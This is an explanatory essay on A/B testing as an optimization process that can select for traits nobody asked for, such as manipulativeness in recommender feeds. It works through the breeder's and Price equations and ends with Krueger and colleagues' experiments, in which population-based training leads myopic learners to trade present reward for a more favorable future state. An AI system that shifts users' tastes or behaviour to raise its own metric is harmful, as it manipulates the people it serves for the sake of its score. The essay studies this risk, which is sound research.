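# A/B testing and long-term holdouts as an optimization process acting on users

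## What is A/B testing, and in what sense does it optimize?

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns the users of an online product to two or more versions of it and compares a metric between the groups. Companies use A/B tests to choose the color of a link, the number of advertisements on a page, the wording of a notification or the formula that ranks posts in a feed. The method resembles a randomized trial in medicine but is cheaper to run. In *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022) describe how firms such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix have invested in it over two decades, and how some have even reorganized their business around experiments.

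Most A/B tests end within weeks. To detect slower effects, some companies also keep a holdout, a random group of users who go without one or more changes for months or years. Each experiment measures the effect of what was changed. A company that runs thousands of experiments in a row, keeping the changes that win and dropping those that lose, is in effect searching for ways to change users' behavior that improve the metric.

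### One change to a video feed

A video recommender works in stages. It pulls a short list of candidates from the whole catalog, and a model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, for example the chance of a click and the watch time after it. A ranking step combines the predictions into a single score and sorts the list by it. A last step adjusts the order, say for variety. The usual ranking formula in the industry is a weighted sum,

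$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ predictions about the user's response and $w_i$ is the weight on it. A model can learn the predictions from logs of past behavior. The weights are another matter, and companies mostly find them by trying values and watching what happens.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at YouTube replaced this step. The old system used a hand-designed formula with settings tuned by an automated search. The new one uses a small neural network to estimate how much more future satisfaction follows if the user clicks a given video than if they leave the page without clicking. Its first version ranked videos by that estimate multiplied by the chance of a click.

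Ideas of this kind usually disappoint. More than half of them bring no meaningful improvement, according to Larsen and colleagues, and in some domains 90% or more of experiments fail. So the team ran a test. Some users got the new ranking (the treatment) and others kept the old one (the control). Because chance alone decides who gets which, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the version. The quantity of interest is the treatment effect, the change in a metric caused by giving users one version instead of another:

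$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\,[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ are the outcomes for user $i$ under the new and old versions, and $E$ denotes an expected value. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so the experimenter subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's and checks whether the difference is large compared with its standard error. The calculation assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users received, which is doubtful when users message each other.

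After about a week, the new ranking had raised YouTube's main metric, a measure of long-term user satisfaction, by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). YouTube then launched it to all users. A refined click model later added 0.66% in its own test, and YouTube launched that too.

Gains this small are normal and hard to detect. The number of users a test needs grows with the inverse square of the effect to be detected. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a retailer with $50 billion in revenue would need 9.2 billion users in each group to detect a 0.02% change, worth $10 million a year.

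People decide whether to launch a change, largely by reading its test metrics, and a good result on the main metric is not enough. A test may compute hundreds or thousands of metrics. A few make up the criterion for success, and others serve as guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes turning a feature on for a small share of people, usually 0.1% at first, and comparing their clicks and abandoned searches with a control group's. Engineers, analysts, and legal and privacy experts then review the data before anyone approves a launch.

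### How much of this goes on

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. The public figures it cites include more than 25,000 a year at Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019) reports that thirteen organizations, including Microsoft and Facebook, together tested more than 100,000 treatments a year. One experiment can contain several treatments, so these counts are not directly comparable. A single user may be in hundreds of experiments at once.

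Google ran 16,871 live experiments on Search in 2023 and made 4,781 launches. The launch decisions also drew on several hundred thousand tests in which paid raters judged the quality of results, so the ratio of launches to live experiments is not a success rate.

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, though durations range from three days to three months. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed unanimously that platforms care most about outcomes they track by the quarter or the year. Ordinary tests are too short to measure these outcomes directly, so the standard practice is to measure for a week or two and extrapolate.

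### Four things "maximize" can mean

People often say that a platform maximizes clicks, time or profit. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that this can mean four things, because a company pursues objectives at four levels.

| Level | What the objective does | Example metric |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Sets the goal for a team or the whole company | Daily active users |
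| Holdback | Judges a team's work over 6–12 months, against a holdout that did not get the new features | Difference in daily active users |
| Launch | Informs the decision on one change, after a test of 1–2 weeks | Difference in clicks |
| Value function | Orders the items on one user's screen | Predicted chance that this user clicks this item |

The bottom row concerns engagement, meaning the actions users take on items, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. The top row is mostly about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and revenue. A company's north-star metric is the long-term business outcome it most wants to raise. A platform can therefore rank by predicted clicks only because earlier tests suggested that doing so brings people back.

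Results at different levels can conflict. In one YouTube test, Wu and colleagues removed the part of their network that accounts for what users do after leaving a page without clicking. The contribution of the watch page, where the recommendations appeared, rose by 0.2%, so a team responsible only for that page would have launched the change. But the main metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%.

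### Learners that look one step ahead, and learners that look further

The choice of value function decides how far ahead the algorithm inside the product looks. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, observed that practical recommenders mostly estimated the user's immediate response and ignored what a recommendation did to later behavior. A system of that type is a myopic learner: it optimizes only the immediate result of each decision. A long-horizon learner optimizes the sum of results over many future steps, usually by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It ranks options by

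$$Q(s,A) = R(s,A) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, A)\, V(s')$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state of the user (history, interests, time of day) and $A$ is the set of items on the screen. $R(s,A)$ is the immediate engagement the system expects. $P(s' \mid s, A)$ is the probability that showing $A$ leaves the user in a new state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of everything that follows. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. When $\gamma = 0$, the second term vanishes and the learner is myopic.

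Suppose video X yields 10 minutes of viewing now and leaves the user in a state worth 20 minutes later, while video Y yields 8 minutes now and leaves the user in a state worth 25. A myopic learner counts only the immediate viewing, so it shows X. A long-horizon learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ also counts discounted future viewing, so it scores X at $10 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$ and Y at $8 + 0.9 \times 25 = 30.5$, and shows Y. Y's score is the same whether the video created an interest in cooking or a fear of missing the next episode. Everything a recommender can gain by changing its user comes from the future viewing that the myopic learner ignores.

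The 2019 description is out of date. YouTube's 2024 ranking function uses long-horizon learning, although it trains on viewing records from the past few days and so learns about only a short stretch of the future. Its designers tested and launched it like any other change, so the launch process can determine how far ahead the product's algorithm optimizes.

### The two loops

There are two optimizations here, one inside the other. The inner loop is the training of a model inside the product, for example to predict clicks. The outer loop is the slower process that changes the product or the training setup, tests the result on users and keeps what scores best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, who have handed much of YouTube's outer loop to software agents, write the pair as a bi-level problem, in which the solution to one optimization is an ingredient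 of another. For the inner loop:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\, \theta, \Phi)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the logs of user behavior it trains on. $\Phi$ is the configuration, meaning everything training takes as given: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the definition of what counts as a reward. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy loss, a measure of the model's error on a task that stands in for the real goal. The operator $\arg\min$ picks the weights that make this loss smallest, and $\theta^*(\Phi)$ is the trained model that results from configuration $\Phi$. The outer loop is

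$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the north-star metric once real users meet the trained model, $\Phi^*$ is the configuration that makes it largest, $\mathcal{G}$ measures constraints such as the cost of training, and $C$ is the limit on them. Guardrail metrics fit in the same slot. In the YouTube system the inner model is itself a long-horizon learner, but the two lines hold just as well for a click predictor.

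Companies don't solve the second line exactly, because they have no formula for $\mathcal{M}$, only noisy and delayed measurements from live users. Instead, a team does hill climbing. It proposes a new configuration, tests it against the current one, keeps it if the treatment effect looks good enough, and repeats the process from there. Until recently, only people did this work. For most of the product (buttons, notifications and layouts, as well as models), $\Phi$ is whatever a team can think of changing.

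Hill climbing works without a theory of why a step improved the metric. Google once tested 41 shades of blue, and Larsen and colleagues credit the result with $200 million in additional yearly revenue. Such a test identifies the winning shade without explaining why it won. Suppose a feed is built on myopic predictions, each an honest estimate of what the user will do next. A team raises the weight on predicted comments, sees more users return the following week, and launches the change. People may have enjoyed the conversations, or the feed may have shown them more quarrels and they came back to answer insults. Either explanation is consistent with the same treatment effect, and the team would launch the change in both cases unless another metric distinguished them.

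### When does influence count as manipulation?

The second story may or may not count as manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions along four axes.

A system has an incentive to change a person's behavior, beliefs or preferences if doing so would raise its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action through the person's state to the system's score. The long-horizon formula above contains such a path, though a system may never act on an incentive it has. Intent requires more than an incentive, because one must be able to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to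 change them. On this view, someone who is aware of the attempt has been persuaded if they assent and coerced if they don't. That division may be too neat, since *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) includes making someone feel guilty among its everyday tactics, and the target can often see that happening. Harm, the last axis, compares how people fare with how they would have fared otherwise. For a feed, the basis of comparison is contentious, because it could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

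Scholars disagree most sharply about whether manipulation requires intent. Daniel Susser and colleagues include intent in their definition. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aim at some result and be reckless about the means. Zachary Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of manipulation by language models. Carroll and colleagues see problems with either approach. Requiring intent makes a definition hard to apply to machines, because nobody has an accepted method for measuring intent in them. But without that requirement, the definition would include accidents, such as a system trying a harmful and covert tactic at random and not repeating it.

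That contrast between accident and plan doesn't hold for an outer loop. A variant may start as an accident, but if it wins its test, it stays in the product because of its effect on users. It then keeps affecting all of them that way, though no one planned it. The "indifference view" in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* can accommodate this case, since it asks whether an influence is non-accidental in terms of its function, and a website's design can have a function that no person or group intended. If manipulation requires intent, the intent has to be the team's, and a team that wanted retention but never asked how it came about looks more like Baron's reckless manipulator than a schemer. It seems best to judge a design on each axis separately and to say which one is in doubt.

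The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that feed algorithms learn to change their users to make them more predictable, but a myopic learner has no incentive to do that. Carroll and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that retraining and tuning systems on short-term metrics could, over many rounds, favor long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits. Can this outer loop of retraining and tuning select manipulation that no component of the product was built to pursue, when most of the people running it want only better metrics next quarter?

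## How strongly can thousands of experiments select for a trait nobody asked for?

A dairy farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk gets a herd that gives more milk and has more of any other traits that tend to accompany high yield. Launch decisions can affect a product in the same way. If manipulative changes raise a company's metric a little more often than honest ones do, launching the changes that raise it makes the product more manipulative, even if nobody measures or wants manipulation. Two equations from breeding and evolutionary theory show how fast this can happen.

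### Launching as selection

Give each proposed change a number $z$ for some trait, such as how manipulative it is. Let $w$ equal 1 if the team launches the change and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar{w}$ be the share of proposals that launch. Then

$$\bar{z}_{\text{launched}} - \bar{z}_{\text{proposed}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The average of a trait $z$ among launched changes differs from its average among all proposals by the covariance between $z$ and launching, $w$, divided by the launch rate, $E[w]$. This is the simplest form of the Price equation from biology, and it holds even if nobody knows $z$. The average of $z$ among launched changes is $E[wz]/E[w]$. Subtracting $E[z]$ gives $(E[wz] - E[w]E[z])/E[w]$, whose numerator is the covariance. The full equation has a second term for differences between offspring and their parents, which is zero here because software copies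 exactly.

The breeder's equation adds the effect of noise:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is how far the selected animals exceed the herd average, and $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation that parents pass on, the rest being luck such as good pasture. For A/B tests, $S$ is the average estimated effect of the launched changes, measured from the average of all proposals, and $R$ is their average true effect, measured the same way. Heritability becomes the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences between changes,

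$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of true effects across proposals and $\sigma_e$ is the standard error of a test. If a trait has correlation $\rho$ with the true effect, and the relation is linear, then each launch adds on average $\rho R / \sigma_\tau$ standard deviations of the trait.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, derived the same relation at Netflix for a practical purpose. They wanted to know how much a company gains on its north-star metric if it launches whatever raises some other, more convenient metric. The expected gain is proportional to

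$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\tau_Y, \tau_S)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\tau_S}^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\tau_Y$ and $\tau_S$ are a change's true effects on the north-star metric and on the convenient one. With manipulativeness in the place of $Y$, the formula describes the growth of a side effect.

### A thousand tests, worked through

Suppose that true effects and estimation errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05%. Then $h^2$ is one half, which is fairly realistic. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) fitted a normal distribution to experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.0182%, and a typical test with 20 million users had a standard error of 0.0224%, so $h^2$ was about 0.4.

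The estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.0707\%$. A change launches when its estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.098%, which is 1.386 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that point 8.3% of the time, so 1,000 tests produce about 83 launches.

The mean of a normal variable above a cutoff is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff divided by the area beyond it. Here that is $0.1527/0.0829 = 1.84$ standard deviations. The average launched change therefore has an estimated gain of $S = 1.84 \times 0.0707\% = 0.130\%$ and a true gain of $R = 0.5 \times 0.130\% = 0.065\%$.

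Suppose manipulativeness has a correlation of 0.2 with the true effect. A true gain of 0.065% is 1.30 standard deviations of the true effects, so each launch adds $0.2 \times 1.30 = 0.26$ standard deviations of manipulativeness, or about 22 standard deviations over 83 launches. With no correlation, the total would still change by chance, typically by about $\sqrt{83} \approx 9$ standard deviations in either direction, which is less than half the change from selection.

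One standard deviation is the ordinary difference between one proposal and the next, perhaps a slightly more urgent wording on a button. Twenty-two such steps in the same direction could be a serious change or a trivial one, and we cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone. The assumed correlation of 0.2 is weak. The trait would account for only 4% of the variance in true effects, and a team reading its results one at a time would never notice it. A company that scored every proposal for manipulativeness could notice, because over 1,000 tests the scores would correlate at about 0.14 with the estimated effects, more than four standard errors from zero.

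### The winner's curse

If effects add up, the 83 launches in this example raised the metric by 5.4%, half the estimated 10.8%. Three or four of them lowered it. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. A change can clear the threshold because it is good or because its test was lucky, and the winners are on average both. In the breeder's equation, the overestimate is $S - R$, the part of the selection differential that brings no response. A trait tied to true effects gains nothing from that part, since luck in a test is unrelated to how manipulative the design was.

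*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this overstatement from another quantity with the same name, the gap between the best estimate and the mean of the truly best option. The overstatement is the quantity that matters for the record of what a company has launched. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that it grows with the noise in the test and the height of the launch threshold, and shrinks as true effects get larger.

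Companies run into it when they add up the year's launches to see what a team achieved. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, took up this problem at Airbnb. Summing only the significant experiments inflates the total, and they proposed a correction. For one test with true effect $\tau$ and launch threshold $c$, the expected overstatement is

$$E\big[(\hat{\tau} - \tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{\tau} > c\}\big] = \sigma_e\, \phi\!\left(\frac{c - \tau}{\sigma_e}\right)$$

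where $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimate, the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the change launches and 0 otherwise, and $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Summing over all 1,000 tests in the example, including the ones that didn't launch, gives 5.4%, exactly the missing half. Nobody knows the true effects, so Lee and Shen's estimator plugs in estimates for them and gets its confidence intervals by resampling, as Mudd and colleagues describe it.

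Chou and colleagues point out that the winner's curse shrinks as each experiment includes more users, while running more experiments only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong total. They propose splitting each experiment's users at random, picking the winner on one part and measuring its effect on the other.

Very small tests can overstate an effect enormously. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of web elements raised the click-through rate by 55% in a test with 919 visits. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, each with roughly two to three million users. They measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

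### How often changes win, and by how much

Launch decisions can select only among changes that have real effects, and most proposed changes have none. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected published success rates, the share of tested ideas that a company believes truly improved its main criterion. They used these rates to calculate the false positive risk, the probability that a change with a statistically significant win has no real effect. That risk also depends on statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect of the size sought.

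| Source | Success rate | False positive risk at 80% power | False positive risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

These figures are rough because the companies count successes differently. The calculation also treats each idea as either a real improvement or exactly neutral, whereas the worked example allows every degree in between. Still, at a company with a low success rate and weak tests, more than half of the wins would be noise and so would not select for any trait.

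Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb search over a year and a half raised conversion by a cumulative 6%, with an average of 0.3% per successful experiment, which implies about 20 successes. At the worked example's rate, 20 launches would add about 5 standard deviations of the trait. Random drift would typically be 4.5, so one team's effect over eighteen months would be hard to distinguish from chance. Selection for an unmeasured trait becomes visible only over many teams or many years.

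The bell curve is the least realistic part of the example. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early draft of the 2020 paper *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, analyzed 1,466 experiments at Bing. The key metric was the rate of successful search sessions. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.036%, about what measurement error alone would produce with a standard error of 0.029%. But the best estimate was 1.525%. The distribution of true effects has fat tails, meaning that very large effects are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The researchers estimated a tail coefficient of 1.15, so the share of ideas with an effect larger than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1.15}$. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, the top 2% of ideas brought 74.8% of the historical gains.

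With a coefficient below 2 the variance is infinite, so $h^2$ is strictly speaking undefined and the breeder's equation fails. The Price equation still holds, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Under fat tails a small significant win is probably luck, as Azevedo and colleagues stress, while a huge one is probably real. A hundred tiny manipulative nudges would then gain less than the worked example suggests. The character of the product would depend more on the traits of the few big winners, and chance would play a larger part because there are so few of them.

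### What weakens the selection, and what strengthens it

Noise quickly weakens selection. If each test in the example had a quarter of the users, the standard error would double to 0.10% and $h^2$ would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. About 40 changes would launch, with a mean true gain of 0.048%, and the trait would rise by about 8 standard deviations, compared with a drift of 6. Some metrics are even noisier. The Bing experiments lasted 11 days on average, and for two metrics of long-run engagement the estimates varied about as much as their standard errors (0.158% against 0.158%, and 0.083% against 0.092%). Single tests of that length could hardly select for long-run engagement, which is one reason test length has such a large effect on which changes win.

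The number of candidates matters because the selected rise grows in proportion to the number of launches while drift grows only with its square root:

| Tests | Launches | Expected rise in the trait (standard deviations) | Typical drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 22 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 829 | 216 | 29 |

A start-up that runs 100 tests will see mostly drift. At 10,000 tests, the low end of what Sigerson and colleagues report for large platforms, even a correlation of 0.05 would produce a rise nearly twice as large as the drift.

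That last row also shows where the model breaks down, because a product can't plausibly become 216 standard deviations more manipulative. The calculation assumes that effects add up. Mudd and colleagues defend this as a good approximation when effects are small and experiments run independently, and Azevedo and colleagues call it a simplification that matches industry practice, since companies mostly run tests in parallel without measuring how changes interact. The assumption is probably harmless over a few dozen launches, but it becomes a problem over hundreds, because a tenth reminder to come back does less than the first and may annoy people, and because later launches replace earlier ones. Easy wins also run out, and *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) treats an average effect of zero or below as realistic for mature programs.

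The direction of selection depends on the sign of the correlation $\rho$. If manipulative changes do no better than others, $\rho$ is zero and only drift remains. If users notice them and leave, $\rho$ is negative, and the same 83 launches would make the product about 22 standard deviations less manipulative. Within one experimentation program, a trait could rise in a team that tests for clicks and fall in a team that tests for subscriptions kept. The relevant correlation is across changes, not across users. People who use an app heavily also tend to stay with it, but this does not show that a change that increases use will make anyone stay. Chou and colleagues draw this distinction for their own metrics.

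Companies have good commercial reasons to strengthen the selection. Sudijono and colleagues treat a program of tests as an optimization problem and find that its total return rises with the number of ideas and the spread of their true effects. The usual significance threshold is too strict for maximizing the metric when launching costs nothing. If the average effect is also zero, the best policy is to launch anything with a positive estimate. In the worked example, this policy would launch 500 changes instead of 83. Each change would add less, but the total true gain would be 14% instead of 5.4%, and the trait would rise by 56 standard deviations instead of 22, against a drift of 22. Real launches do have costs, and Azevedo and colleagues show that with fat tails even a small cost makes a strict threshold sensible.

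A company can run more tests without having more users. In the Bing data, splitting the same users among 20% more experiments would have raised the expected gains by 18.5%. Bing was limited more by ideas than by traffic, so anything that supplies more ideas, including software agents, makes the selection stronger.

### Insight, mutation and the comparison with evolution

A/B testing differs from cattle breeding in that engineers design the changes they propose. A modest bias in those proposals can cancel or double the effect of the experiments. Let $\bar{z}$ be the average manipulativeness of everything a team proposes, with zero meaning neutral. In the worked example, the average launched change then has a manipulativeness of $\bar{z} + 0.26$. If the team's scruples keep $\bar{z}$ at $-0.26$, its launches leave the product no more manipulative than before. If its engineers have learned that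 urgency sells and $\bar{z}$ is $+0.26$, the product becomes more manipulative twice as fast as it would through selection alone.

Engineers are not good at predicting how their changes will affect the metric. The teams behind the success rates above presumably believed in their ideas, but most of the ideas failed. Sudijono and colleagues find that true effects in three programs at Netflix center near zero. At Bing the estimated average was slightly negative, so launching everything would have made the product worse. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, describes a 2012 proposal at Bing to lengthen ad headlines by adding the line of text beneath them. The proposal sat in the backlog for over six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code, and it became the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

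Proposals resemble mutations only in that their effects on the metric scatter around zero. A random edit to a program's code would usually crash it, while an engineer's proposal is a working design based on knowledge of people, which is where the large successes come from.

Forecasting may also improve. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) evaluates UX-1, a model that predicts the results of website tests, on 318 completed experiments. The new variant had won in 137 of them (43%). Of the 126 variants UX-1 predicted would win, 118 had won (94%). This accuracy, measured after the fact on one collection of tests, may not carry over to a mature product where wins are rarer. But a company that screens ideas this way selects on its metric twice, first by forecast and then by experiment, so the correlated trait begins to rise before any user sees a change.

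If every update to a chatbot were a random mutation, and the company kept only the updates that raised retention, A/B testing would be evolutionary optimization with retention as fitness. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains that evolution needs entities that replicate, vary and undergo selection, and argues that companies barely evolve because they cannot copy themselves faithfully. Their products meet the replication requirement better, since a launch copies the winning version to every user and makes it the starting point for the next round. The comparison with evolution also explains how a product can acquire an unwanted trait. One new line in a chatbot's standing instructions, written for a rare case, can alter its replies to every question. Similarly, some genes affect several traits at once, so selection for one of those traits carries the others along.

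The comparison holds less well for the way variants compete. In a population of organisms, many variants compete at once and recombine, while most product tests compare one new version with the current one. The people choosing also know what each change is and can reject a winner because they dislike how it wins, whereas natural selection involves no such review. But reviewers can only reject what they notice, and a correlation of 0.2 spread over 83 ordinary-looking launches is hard to notice.

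A/B testing can shape a product even though each launch decision carries at most one bit of information. In the worked example, where 92% of the decisions are a predictable no, each carries about 0.41 bits, or some 410 bits in 1,000 tests. That is far less than a neural network absorbs in training, but it limits only how much the tests can reveal about which designs work. Most of the detail in a product comes from the people and models that write the proposals, so the tests only have to favor some finished designs over others. A/B testing also gets more out of each bit than a market does, because it ties each result to a single change. A bankruptcy is one bit spread over billions of decisions, and nobody can tell which of them was fatal.

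## Can an outer loop make a short-sighted learner behave as if it were far-sighted?

The breeding arithmetic depends on the assumption that manipulative changes win slightly more often than honest ones. This assumption needs justification when the gains from changing users arrive after the period a myopic learner optimizes over. Carroll and colleagues suspected an outer-loop effect, and an earlier experiment on toy learners had shown how such an effect can arise.

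In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) put an outer loop around myopic learners. The learners behaved as intended on their own, but under the outer loop many gave up immediate reward to get more later, even though the performance measure had not changed. The idea first appeared in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues.

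### Better predictions or more predictable users

If designers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve by learning more about its users or because its users become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such a change in users auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's own behavior has changed the data or users it faces.

The mix of users can shift, as when an outlet's inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. The same users' tastes can also shift. People who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more accurate afterwards, so they may click on more like it. Neither kind of shift is bad in itself. For example, a collision warning system is installed to prevent the collisions it predicts, which makes its predictions false.

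In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are harder to predict than others. A myopic learner gets no signal about who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden from it. An outer loop that compares recommenders after several rounds can reveal the incentive. Even then, a recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

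Hiding an incentive from a learner is a weaker safeguard than forbidding the behavior it encourages. A learner with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to protect them.

### An outer loop that copies the winners

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training, which tunes many learners at once by a simple form of evolution:

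1. Train the learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, for a set number of steps $T$, called the interval.
2. Score every learner. In the two tests described next, the score was the result of the last step alone.
3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. Randomly adjust the settings of all learners, such as the learning rate, and start again.

Many tuning methods adjust only the settings. Population-based training also copies the trained weights, so it can select a behavior directly, and it does this many times within one training run.

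### Two tests of short-sightedness

Both tests are meant to be so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In each, a learner can accept less reward now to make its environment more favorable later. It passes if it doesn't make this trade.

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. The learner guesses two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, each with an average of zero:

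$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

The hidden state $s$ is 0 or 1. When $s = 0$, the first number is always exactly zero and therefore trivial to predict. The state for the next round becomes 0 if the learner's guess for the second number, $\hat{y}_2$, exceeds 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The expected squared error in a round is

$$\hat{y}_1^2 + \hat{y}_2^2 + s\,\sigma^2 + 1$$

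so the best guess for the present round is always zero for both numbers. A guess just above 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from the error in the next round. Over many rounds, the wrong guess pays whenever $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.25.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

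| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The inner loop was REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with the discount factor set to zero, so it should learn to defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because it shows that the learner is taking future rewards into account.

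The myopic learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma and found more failures with larger populations and with shorter intervals between outer-loop steps. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, which the outer loop then copies. Shorter intervals let it copy learners more often.

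### Why a score from a single round was enough

The obvious explanation is that an outer loop works over a longer period than the learner inside it. To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. The reward table implies this result, because cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains a whole point in the next.

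But population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of 1, when it scored each learner on one round and copied the winners at once. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round as well, so it is probably in the favorable state. The reward table allows a short derivation. Let $p$ be the chance that the learner cooperates this round and $q$ the chance that the previous move in its environment was to cooperate. The expected reward is

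$$E[R] = q - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The inner loop treats $q$ as fixed, so each increase in $p$ lowers the reward and the learner drifts toward defection. Population-based training uses the same one-round score but compares whole learners, whose past actions affect their current rewards. If a learner's policy changes slowly, $q$ is about equal to $p$ and the expected reward becomes $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$, so the comparison favors learners that cooperate more.

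Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defection. It earns 1/2, the best score, and the outer loop copies it over a second learner. In the next round the second learner earns 1/2, because the last move in its own environment was cooperative, while the original defector earns −1/2, the worst score. The outer loop overwrites the original defector with a copy of the other defector, which changes nothing. They end the example there and say the cycle repeats, but it can be continued using the reward table. One round later, each defector has had its single good round and now earns −1/2. The three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors with copies of cooperators.

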